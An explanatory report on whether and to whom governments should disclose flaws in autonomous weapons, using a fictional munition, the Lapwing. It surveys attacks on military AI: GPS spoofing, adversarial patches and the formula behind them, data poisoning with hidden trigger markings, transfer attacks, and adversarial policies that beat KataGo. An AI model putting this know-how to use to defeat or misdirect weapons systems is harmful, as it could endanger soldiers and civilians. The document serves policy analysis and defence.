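# Disclosing the weaknesses of autonomous weapons: security risks and the need for oversight

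## What is a weakness in an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to disclose one?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons fail in some conditions. People outside a weapon's programme, such as legislators, auditors, independent testers and courts, need to know about those failures to judge whether the weapon is safe and lawful, but an enemy who learns about them may be able to defeat it. Governments therefore have to decide how much to disclose about a flaw, and to whom.

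In a fictional case, an army buys the Lapwing, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its software looks for armoured vehicles and usually finds them. The army's testers discover that when the sun is low on winter mornings and afternoons, the software sometimes mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and the Lapwing attacks it. They also find that the Lapwing will attack a cheap decoy in the same light. A lawyer who must decide where the army may use the weapon needs to know about the tractors, because the attacks could kill farmers. But an enemy who obtains the lawyer's memo learns when to put out decoys.

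Weapons of roughly this kind have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around 2024, and attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to such machines. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. When soldiers use a weapon this way, nobody can correct the software's mistakes.

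### Which weapons count as autonomous

States have argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon for more than a decade. Much of the argument has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft dated 18 December, characterises such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Lapwing fits this description, which still applies if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand ("armoured vehicles in this valley").

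The group changed the wording before it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the final version covers weapons and components "operating together", without requiring functional integration, and adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The group's chair held that the first change did not alter the meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a networked force, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it and a launcher somewhere else may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under the looser wording, all of these might be parts of an autonomous weapon. This matters when looking for weaknesses, because the software that confuses tractors with armour could run on a server that nobody thinks of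 as a weapon. The report is not a treaty, and when the states met again in November 2026 they agreed only to more talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The chair also explained how to read the new text, in a session for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. He said that a system is judged by its capability, whatever its designers intended. A munition built to destroy vehicles is therefore not exempt, because people sit in vehicles. He also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have selected themselves and a class of targets, such as "any armoured vehicle in the valley", from which the system selects.

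A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person watches the video, chooses the target and orders the strike. A guided missile steers itself towards a target that a person has already chosen. It can miss, and the person can choose badly, but its guidance does not select a tractor as a target by mistaking it for a tank. Some munitions both select a target and steer themselves to it, which is why the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, in the text that Scharre (2023) annotated, covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

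Real weapons are often hard to classify as autonomous or not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several examples. The Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could carry on after losing the radio link. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can perform a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Such approval affects how much harm a weakness can do. A fault that mislabels tractors does little damage while an alert operator checks every target, but if the army removes that check, the same fault can kill people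 without any change to the software.

### Weakness and vulnerability

A weakness is any condition in which a weapon fails or performs worse than its users expect, whether or not an enemy causes it. The Lapwing's forty-minute limit on flight time is not a weakness if it is in the manual, but the Lapwing does have a weakness if cold air makes it crash after twenty-five minutes.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an enemy can deliberately cause or exploit. If one Lapwing in fifty fails to explode, at random, that is a weakness but not a vulnerability, because an enemy can neither trigger the failure nor plan around it. Just Security lists unanticipated interactions with the environment, hacking and unintended engagements among the dangers that remain in autonomous systems, and of these only hacking requires an enemy.

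The tractor fault belongs under both headings. The Lapwing's software can mislabel a tractor without being attacked, and an enemy can cause the same error at will with a decoy. An enemy who can choose to fight in bad light may not even need the decoy. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes the scholar Jon Lindsay as saying that adversaries "have incentives to move conflict in unexpected directions", towards situations that nobody trained the system for.

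So whether a weakness is also a vulnerability depends on what the enemy knows. If a fault follows a pattern, anyone who learns the pattern and can act on it can exploit the fault. This rules out a policy of publishing safety faults and keeping security faults secret, because the same fault can be both, as it is in the Lapwing.

### Detail and audience

Disclosure means telling a given audience about a weakness at a given level of detail. Publication is disclosure to everyone, and there are many options between that and silence. The table shows how the value of a disclosure changes as the army adds detail about the Lapwing.

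| Level of detail | What the army discloses | Use to a reviewer | Use to an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem exists | One of its munitions has a targeting fault | Grounds for asking questions | Almost none |
| Kind of problem | The software confuses some civilian vehicles with military ones | Evidence that civilians are at risk | A hint that decoys may work |
| Conditions | The confusion occurs in low winter light | Enough to restrict the weapon's use | Times at which to exploit the fault |
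| Named system | The munition is the Lapwing | A link to a contract, a unit and past strikes | Knowledge of which forces to try it on |
| Steps to reproduce | A full recipe for a decoy that draws fire | A way to test a repair | A countermeasure without trial and error |

Disclosures do not always follow this order. An auditor can name the Lapwing and record an unresolved fault without saying what kind of fault it is. An army that owns only one type of loitering munition identifies it as soon as it describes the problem. The levels also differ in how much they help reviewers and enemies. Someone who wants to protect farmers has most of what she needs once she knows the conditions, and the recipe adds little unless she also has to confirm that a repair works. The recipe saves an enemy more work than any other level.

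The other scale is audience. Operators need to know which system is affected and under what conditions, but not the recipe. For them, the disclosure could perhaps be one line in the manual telling them not to launch over farmland when the sun is low. Legal reviewers need to know the conditions and how often the error occurs, because they decide whether the army may use the weapon and under what limits. A legislative committee needs less detail. If it knows the kind of problem, the number of weapons affected and the promised repair date, it can withhold money until the repair is made. Allies who have bought the Lapwing, or whose troops fight beside it, need much the same information as the operators. Rivals would ordinarily be told nothing, and the public might be told only that a munition has a targeting fault.

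The risk of disclosing a weakness depends on who learns of it as well as how many people do. The army trusts its operators, but their manual goes to thousands of soldiers, some of whom the enemy may capture along with it. A committee has only a few dozen members and staff, but its members often speak in public and could reveal the weakness. Publication differs from these other disclosures because the army cannot take it back or find out who has read it.

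### Two meanings of transparency

Knuckey (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, asked what kinds of information about these weapons governments should share, with whom and on what basis. The first two questions correspond to detail and audience. The third concerns what entitles an audience to the information. A legislature votes the money, an ally has a purchase contract, and a rival might have a treaty. At the time, most legal argument about autonomous weapons rested on forecasts of what they might one day do. Knuckey pointed out that a conclusive judgement requires detailed information about the weapon as a state has developed or used it. A lawyer who has only the Lapwing's sales brochure can say that the weapon would be lawful if it could tell tractors from armour, but not whether it can.

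Knuckey writes about outsiders' access to information. In military documents, "transparency" often means that the people who use a machine can understand it. Marijan calls this "internal transparency" and contrasts it with "external transparency", which is openness towards other states and the public. Her clearest example of the internal kind is the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025. Under the declaration, methods, data and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". An army could fully meet that standard without telling outsiders anything.

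The same split appears in the UN talks. The GGE on LAWS wanted commanders and operators to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pressed states to keep requirements of predictability and explainability. The United Nations transcript shows that, before the final report was adopted, Türkiye stated that nothing in it should oblige states to share source code or training data. These positions don't conflict, because Türkiye was talking about sharing with outsiders.

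People disagree about how deeply users need to understand the machine. The philosopher Nathan Wood, whom Marijan discusses, thinks commanders do not need an explanation of how the system works as long as they know "when it will function correctly and when it won't". That is, they need to know its weaknesses. Marijan replies that investigators of a suspected war crime also need some explanation, to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault. For deep neural networks, a good explanation may not exist. The techniques for producing one yield approximations, which some scholars call "ersatz understanding". The Lapwing's makers may know that it attacks tractors in low light but not why. If so, they cannot be sure that low light is the only trigger, and even a reviewer with full clearance could not find out from them.

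People can also have access to information about a weapon without understanding how it will behave. If the army posted the Lapwing's source code on the internet, anyone could read it, but an operator at dusk would be no better at judging when to hold fire. An army can also share some information about its internal checks with outsiders without exposing any particular flaw. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed that states exchange their procedures for deploying these weapons and describe the degree of human control over them.

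### Levels of official secrecy

Governments use classification to limit who receives a disclosure. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels based on the harm officials expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A reader must have both clearance at the right level and a need to know the information. Special access programmes restrict access further.

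A 2010 order created a separate category, controlled unclassified information, for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It includes much technical data about military equipment. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, so engineers at a contractor can work with it, while a journalist cannot expect to get a copy just by asking.

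Details of the same fault can have different levels of secrecy. The recipe for a decoy that fools the Lapwing might be Secret, the ordinary test data controlled but unclassified, and a sentence about "target identification" public. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule often work for the department that bought the weapon.

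### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The main argument for secrecy is that a fault can take longer to repair than to exploit. To repair the Lapwing, its makers have to collect winter images, retrain the software, test it again and update every munition in store. An enemy who knows the fault can have decoys in the field long before that, and soldiers who were relying on the munition may die. Secrecy can also protect civilians, since an enemy who can draw the Lapwing's fire can draw it towards a village. Marijan wants far more transparency than armies now offer, but accepts that too much openness could show hostile actors how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation.

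Secrecy, however, does not fix the weakness. The munition will keep hitting tractors as long as the people who could stop it don't know about the problem, and the enemy may work out the pattern by watching where the munitions land. Secrecy also leaves the programme and its suppliers to assess their own work, and Marijan warns that developers can game the self-certification they offer to military buyers. Scientists from other safety-critical fields might notice what the programme had missed if they had the facts. Marijan also argues that silence between states creates suspicion and pushes each side to build in secret.

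The time argument is a strong reason not to publish the conditions or the recipe, but it does little to justify withholding them from a cleared lawyer or a closed committee. Neither is the enemy, and the added risk of a leak is small compared with the risk of an unlawful strike. The farmers are the hard case because they are members of the public without clearance, and they would need to know the conditions. A warning to keep tractors off the fields when the sun is low could save some of them, but the enemy would read it the same day.

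## What weaknesses do these weapons have, and what could an enemy do with the knowledge?

Low winter light can defeat a weapon like the Lapwing, and so can weaknesses in its satellite receiver, ordinary program code and flight patterns. The table gives an example of each main kind of weakness and shows how quickly each is usually fixed, which limits how long an enemy can exploit it.

| Kind of weakness | How it might affect the Lapwing | Repair |
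|---|---|---|
| Jammed or deceived sensors and navigation | A false satellite signal leads it to search the wrong valley | Slow, because it often needs new hardware |
| Conditions unlike the training data | It attacks tractors when the sun is low | Slow, because the software needs new pictures and new tests |
| Adversarial examples | A printed pattern makes it overlook a lorry | Fairly quick for a known pattern, but no complete cure exists |
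| Tampered training data | Planted pictures have taught it to ignore vehicles with a certain marking | Slow, and impossible until someone finds the tampering |
| Predictable behaviour | It always attacks the nearest target, so the enemy puts a cheap one in front | Quick for a single habit, but no complete cure exists |
| Ordinary software flaws | A malformed message crashes its flight computer | Quick to write, slower to install |

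### Jammed and deceived sensors

A satellite receiver calculates its position from radio signals that are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise, so the weapon can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, and the weapon calculates a wrong position with no sign of an error. Spoofing is probably more dangerous to bystanders. If a commander has confined the Lapwing to one valley because no civilians live there, a false position can send it looking for targets in the next valley while its software still registers that it is inside the limits.

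Enemies can also blind or mislead cameras, radars and heat sensors. Armies have adopted autonomy partly to escape jamming, since a drone that needs no pilot can continue its mission after losing its radio link, as the drones in Operation Spiderweb could. But such a drone depends entirely on its own sensors, which gives the enemy more reason to attack them.

Every army knows that jammers work against satellite navigation, so an enemy would learn very little from a report that the Lapwing is susceptible to them. The enemy would learn more from finding out what the Lapwing does after it loses the signal. Jamming alone will stop it if it crashes, but not if it continues by matching the ground below to a stored map.

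A weapon with several sensors can use software to compare their readings and reject one that disagrees with the rest. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) illustrates this approach with a dataset of 3,726 samples that combine three kinds of image. Infrared images show differences in temperature and material, polarisation images show how surfaces reflect light, and multispectral images record a material's signature at several wavelengths. The targets include both plastic and metal tanks. A plastic tank of the right shape may fool an ordinary camera, but it would have to resemble metal in the other images too. An army would have to fit new sensors to its stored munitions to give them this ability, because a software update would not be enough. The sensors would add weight and cost to a weapon that destroys itself on first use.

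### Conditions unlike the training data

Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples and can fail when conditions differ from those examples, a problem researchers call distribution shift or domain shift. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes a case that is harder to spot, in which developers train a weapon on pictures from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it until it does well there. The adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them, and the developers don't notice because they never tested it there.

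A trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, shows how easily people can exploit such a gap. The agency was developing a sensor to warn a squad of approaching people. Paul Scharre describes the trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged Marines to get close enough to touch it undetected. Eight tried, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one advanced while holding a stripped fir tree in front of him. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) adds that the sensor stood in an exposed location.

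A DARPA official told Scharre this anecdote, and it comes without figures on how often the sensor detected people who walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. Still, the anecdote suggests that an enemy could work out a weapon's faults from a description of its training data, so that description may be as sensitive as a list of known failures. Nobody gave the Marines a list of the sensor's faults, but they knew that it had learned from people walking, apparently because they had done the walking, and they worked out its faults within a day.

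More systematic tests have followed. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those kinds, with and without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it identifies and locates vehicles, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and still clearly visible, so the detector's main problem was telling similar types apart. A weapon with this problem could mistake a friendly tank for a hostile one.

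The team then tried a repair that needed no new photographs of the target vehicles. They used image-editing AI to add foliage, netting and other camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 points lost, and left performance on uncamouflaged vehicles about the same. For multispectral camouflage, which the tool could not draw convincingly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied enough between runs that this may be chance. After the team trained the tool on 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose to 76.5. Developers can therefore start to fix a weakness without waiting for new photographs of camouflaged tanks, but they have to know what the weakness is.

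Retraining can also make test results misleading. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), also at TNO, tested CLIP models, which match images to text, on 18 kinds of military vehicle. They covered between 0% and 100% of each image with simulated rain, snow or larger obstructions. Retraining only the last stage of one model raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its robustness score under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. That score is the model's average accuracy across all levels of snow divided by its accuracy on clear images, which implies an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% afterwards. The retrained model was therefore no worse in snow than the original, but a buyer who saw only the 88% would greatly overestimate how well it performs there.

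Larger models may be more robust. In one of the families that van Woerden and colleagues tested, average robustness rose from 56.0% to 76.6% as the models grew about twentyfold. But *SULAND v2* (2026), which tested landmine detection on images from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings. The ranking of the detectors also changed there, so an army that buys the detector that did best at its own test range could get the wrong one for the place where it will fight. The two results may differ partly because simulated snow hides parts of a familiar picture, whereas new terrain changes the whole scene.

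### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give the standard formula for the attacker's problem:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ

Here x is the original image, for example a lorry photographed from above, and y is the correct answer, "lorry". The model is f, and δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the image, so f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Δ (capital delta) is the set of changes the attacker may make, and "max" means that the attacker looks for the one with the largest loss. The attacker does not change f, which developers adjust during training to make the loss small.

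The limit Δ is essential because anyone can fool a model by replacing the whole picture. It may allow each pixel to change only by an amount too small for people to notice. For a printed patch, it allows large changes inside a small area and none outside it.

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes several image-recognition errors. Slight changes to images made models label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, a barely visible change to the lighting on a stop sign made an AI system read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy could use such errors to hide its own vehicles. It could also try to make a weapon fire on the forces using it or on civilians, such as those in a school bus that a human operator would have recognised.

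Wang, Lau and colleagues tested how printed patches on car roofs affect a car detector that uses images of a side street taken from above. The detector gives each car a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The patches lowered average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. The team then trained a detector on pictures with the background blacked out and random patches on the cars, so that it would learn to rely on the car itself. Its confidence fell only from 0.92 to 0.75. In digital tests against attackers who knew about the defence, it scored 0.62, but the best of several modified attacks lowered this to 0.48, just below the threshold.

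The defence also made the detector perform worse on footage blurred by motion, where its confidence in cars without patches was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a detector that had ordinary retraining. In a weapon, the same defence would protect against a deliberate attack but make an ordinary failure more likely. The tests used civilian cars, and the main ones used only 63 images, so the results are weak evidence about any particular weapon.

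Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the patch arrangement that worked best in simulation was not the best outdoors. An enemy therefore has to test its attacks in the field, and a report of successful outdoor trials against a named weapon would spare it much of that work. Disclosing only that image recognition is open to such attacks would hardly help, because that has been public for years.

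Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patches existed for this problem, because it comes from inherent weaknesses of deep learning. The ARMOR results are somewhat more encouraging, since developers can now reduce the effect of a given kind of attack a good deal, but they still cannot rule out new kinds of attack.

### Transfer, and the limits of hiding a model

An attacker who has a copy of the Lapwing's model can search for a solution to the formula directly. Keeping the model secret gives less protection than an army might expect, because an attack built on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, distinguishes transfer between model designs, between tasks and between training datasets. An attack that transfers well probably exploits a weakness that many models share. An enemy can then develop the attack on a stand-in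 and use it against a model it has never seen.

This is easier when a weapon's model is adapted from a public one. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that large models are few and often public, so an enemy can download one and study it. Developers who adapt the same model for a weapon change only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the rest are likely to survive. In the side-street tests, a patch designed against the original detector cut the confidence of a retrained version from 0.96 to 0.36, although the attackers had no access to that version. Feldman and colleagues also warn that an army with one model in all its weapons has a single point of failure, and they recommend using several different models and rebuilding them regularly.

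But transfer is unreliable. When Wang, Lau and colleagues tried the patch on a much smaller detector of a newer design, its confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, which was still above the threshold. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen model. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), attacks that rely on transfer are not guaranteed to succeed. A tank crew relying on a printed pattern for protection may get only one attempt, whereas researchers can average over many.

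Hiding the model thus leaves the enemy unsure whether an attack will work, and that doubt has some military value. An official test result could remove it. If the army published that a certain kind of pattern defeats the Lapwing, the enemy would know that its stand-in was good enough, even if the army never released any code.

### Tampered training data

An enemy can also interfere before the weapon is built, by planting altered or mislabelled examples in the data from which its software will learn. This is called data poisoning. The poisoned model may perform badly in general, or it may work normally until it encounters a certain marking and then make the error the attacker intended. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the second kind of damage, because the testers do not know which marking to try.

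Military images are scarce, which gives developers a reason to collect them from public sources. Van Woerden and colleagues compiled their vehicle pictures this way, with about 50 for each type, and Stein and colleagues took their camouflaged test pictures from the web. Neither team was building a weapon or reported tampering. In such a small collection, one bad picture has a larger effect, but a person can check every picture, which is impossible with the enormous collections used to train general-purpose models.

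A list of data sources would show an enemy where to plant examples that the next version would train on. Keeping the sources secret protects them only partly, because attackers can sometimes learn about a finished model's training data by querying the model, a technique that Amoroso and colleagues call model inversion. If a report revealed the marking that triggers an existing fault, any enemy could use it, even one that hadn't planted the fault.

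Once developers know which examples are bad, they can delete them, retrain the model and test it again. This is slow but straightforward. If they only suspect tampering, they may have to discard a whole dataset, and they cannot be certain that its replacement is clean.

### Predictable behaviour

Opponents can beat a machine by learning how it behaves, even when it is far better than they are at the task. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the copy's evaluation of any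 position but had no access to KataGo's internal settings.

The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, and won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% when it examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

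This adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its trick by studying records of its games. Playing without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against one other Go program and 3.5% against another, but human players later beat several other programs with the same idea. A person who understands a weakness can adapt to a new opponent in a way that the original attack cannot, so a clear written description of a flaw may help an enemy more than working attack software does.

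KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that showed the ring trick. The adversary then lost all 50 games in one test. After roughly 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of its games with a slightly different version of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether more thorough repairs would last. They tested KataGo after further practice on such positions, another version that they put through nine rounds of attack and repair, and a new Go program that they built with a different kind of neural network.

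| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions | Did not lose to the original adversary | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% to one adversary at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096; lost 42% to another at 65,536 |
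| Different neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 positions per move | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

*Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the attack with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. The repairs also made new attacks harder to find. But none of them eliminated the weakness, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring trick, which amateur players easily learn to avoid. The team also found an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

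In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences that blocked them. Someone who privately gives developers a working attack therefore saves them most of the computing, but an enemy given the same attack would also be spared the search.

The researchers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo, whereas an enemy would need a captured Lapwing or a very good simulation of one. But Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, so defending an AI system should be easier there than on a battlefield. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

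Results from smaller games are mixed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attack that removes carefully chosen options from game-playing programs, including several that play simple forms of poker. The programs did not recover with longer training, and the attack carried over from one program to another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an adversary that cut the score of a program in a cooperative cooking game from 240 to 4.6. In another small game, the researchers also trained programs that held up well against such attacks. Nobody has yet shown that this training works for a system as complex as a weapon.

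A weapon's habits might include the order in which it attacks targets, its angle of approach or its response to losing a signal. Enemy soldiers can learn some of these by watching, much as the expert learned from game records. If a habit comes from an explicit rule, a programmer can change the rule quickly. If the software learned the habit, developers have to retrain and retest the software, and they may only replace the habit with another.

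### Ordinary software flaws

Autonomous weapons also contain a lot of conventional code, which runs the radio, steers the aircraft and stores data. An error in that code may let an enemy crash the system or, in the worst case, take control of it. The enemy needs a way to get data into the weapon, such as its radio link or a maintenance computer. With that access, a precise description of the flaw is very useful, because the same input will usually have the same effect on every copy of the software, whereas a printed pattern may fail when the light changes.

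Programmers can often repair such a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, without collecting pictures or retraining anything. Machines now do part of this work. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which computers had to find and patch flawed code within seconds, a job that normally took months, while also looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. An enemy with a copy of a weapon's software can use the same methods and may find a flaw that nobody has disclosed.

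Installing a fix can take much longer than writing it, because every stored munition needs the update and testers must check that the new code has not broken something else.

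## When does publishing a weakness help the attacker more than the defender?

Publishing a flaw informs the enemy and the people who could repair it at the same time, so the harm depends largely on which of them acts first. Most of the theory on this question comes from computer security, where people have debated it for decades. In that field, the attacker is whoever exploits a flaw and the defender is whoever owns the system. These terms can be confusing when applied to weapons, because the army that owns the Lapwing is the defender even when it is using the munition to attack a tank.

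### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern preference for openness in computer security to this rule, which Claude Shannon later restated as "The enemy knows the system being used". Modern ciphers follow the rule by using a public method and relying for protection on a key, a long random number that each user keeps secret and can replace if someone steals it.

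Kerckhoffs's principle does not require owners to publish everything, although people often treat it that way when they shorten it to "no security through obscurity". An owner may still keep a design secret even if it would survive exposure. Hall and colleagues accept that this can help, because attackers must first work out how the system operates, but they object to obscurity as the main protection. The principle is also advice to designers, and it does not oblige an owner who has just found a flaw to announce it before repairing it.

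Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Users can easily have different keys in different places and at different times, which limits the damage from a leak. If the key is random, they can also calculate how much work an enemy would need to do to guess it. The army could protect the Lapwing's radio commands with a random key and change it every day. The low-light fault has neither advantage. Every Lapwing shares it, and the army cannot change it overnight. Nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to notice it, so an army that counts on the fault going unnoticed is relying on obscurity.

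The Lapwing's owner may have to rely on secrecy for a while. Princeton CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean. No encryption key can hide the ship, so the navy has to keep the route secret. The Lapwing's owner is in a similar position until someone builds image-recognition software that still works after an enemy has studied it. The repeated failures to make Go programs robust suggest that this is some way off. The principle against relying on secrecy is therefore a good reason to distrust the Lapwing and repair it quickly, but not to publish the hours at which it fails.

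### Swire's model

The military slogan "loose lips sink ships" seems to contradict the programmers' slogan. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each is right. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the problem or alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases, shown here with examples from the Lapwing.

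| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: jammers work against satellite navigation | Open source: a bug in free radio software that hackers already exploit and many drone makers use |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the hours at which the Lapwing attacks decoys | Information sharing: a flaw in a camera that several allied armies have also bought |

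In the model, hiding a defence works best when attackers rarely get a second attempt, learn little from each one, and cannot tell each other what they learned. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but if he survives, or his friends see him fall, later trespassers will walk around it. Usually, none of these three conditions holds for computer systems. Swire noted that the US military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and that players of a new video game share its secrets online almost as soon as it appears.

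An enemy facing the Lapwing falls somewhere between the trespasser and the gamers. At the start of a war its troops have never met the munition, and each encounter may kill the people who could have learned from it. By the end of a winter they have seen a few hundred attacks and can compare by radio which tractors burned and at what time of day. Secrecy about the light fault is therefore most useful in the first weeks and becomes less useful as the fighting goes on.

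The security researcher Dave Aitel thought that Swire had conflated two meanings of "attack". *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) points out that someone looking for flaws in a program can normally run a private copy as often as he likes, whatever defences the live system has. Swire replied that attackers sometimes cannot get a private copy. This distinction is useful for weapons. An enemy that has only watched Lapwings in flight must learn slowly, but an enemy that digs an unexploded one out of a field can test its software thousands of times indoors, after which the number of battlefield encounters hardly matters.

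It is also easy to misjudge how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, and imitated one saying, "Oh, no, that'll take them weeks to figure out." Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

Whether defenders can adapt depends on how they are organised. A software company with millions of customers cannot tell them all to install a patch without hackers hearing about it, so it loses little by announcing the flaw along with the patch. An army knows who its own people are and can order them to fix a flaw without publicising it. This is why Swire concluded that disclosure in military settings tends to help attackers more than defenders. His conclusion fits the Lapwing if one army holds the whole stock in three depots, but it fits less well if the maker has sold the munition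 to twenty countries, some of which leak information.

Swire also wrote in the 2001 draft that defenders in wartime should assume the enemy knows about any flaw that they know about. This is in tension with the later conclusion, but an army can act on both. It can plan its operations as if the enemy knew about the light fault and still not publish it, so that an enemy who doesn't know about it has to find it.

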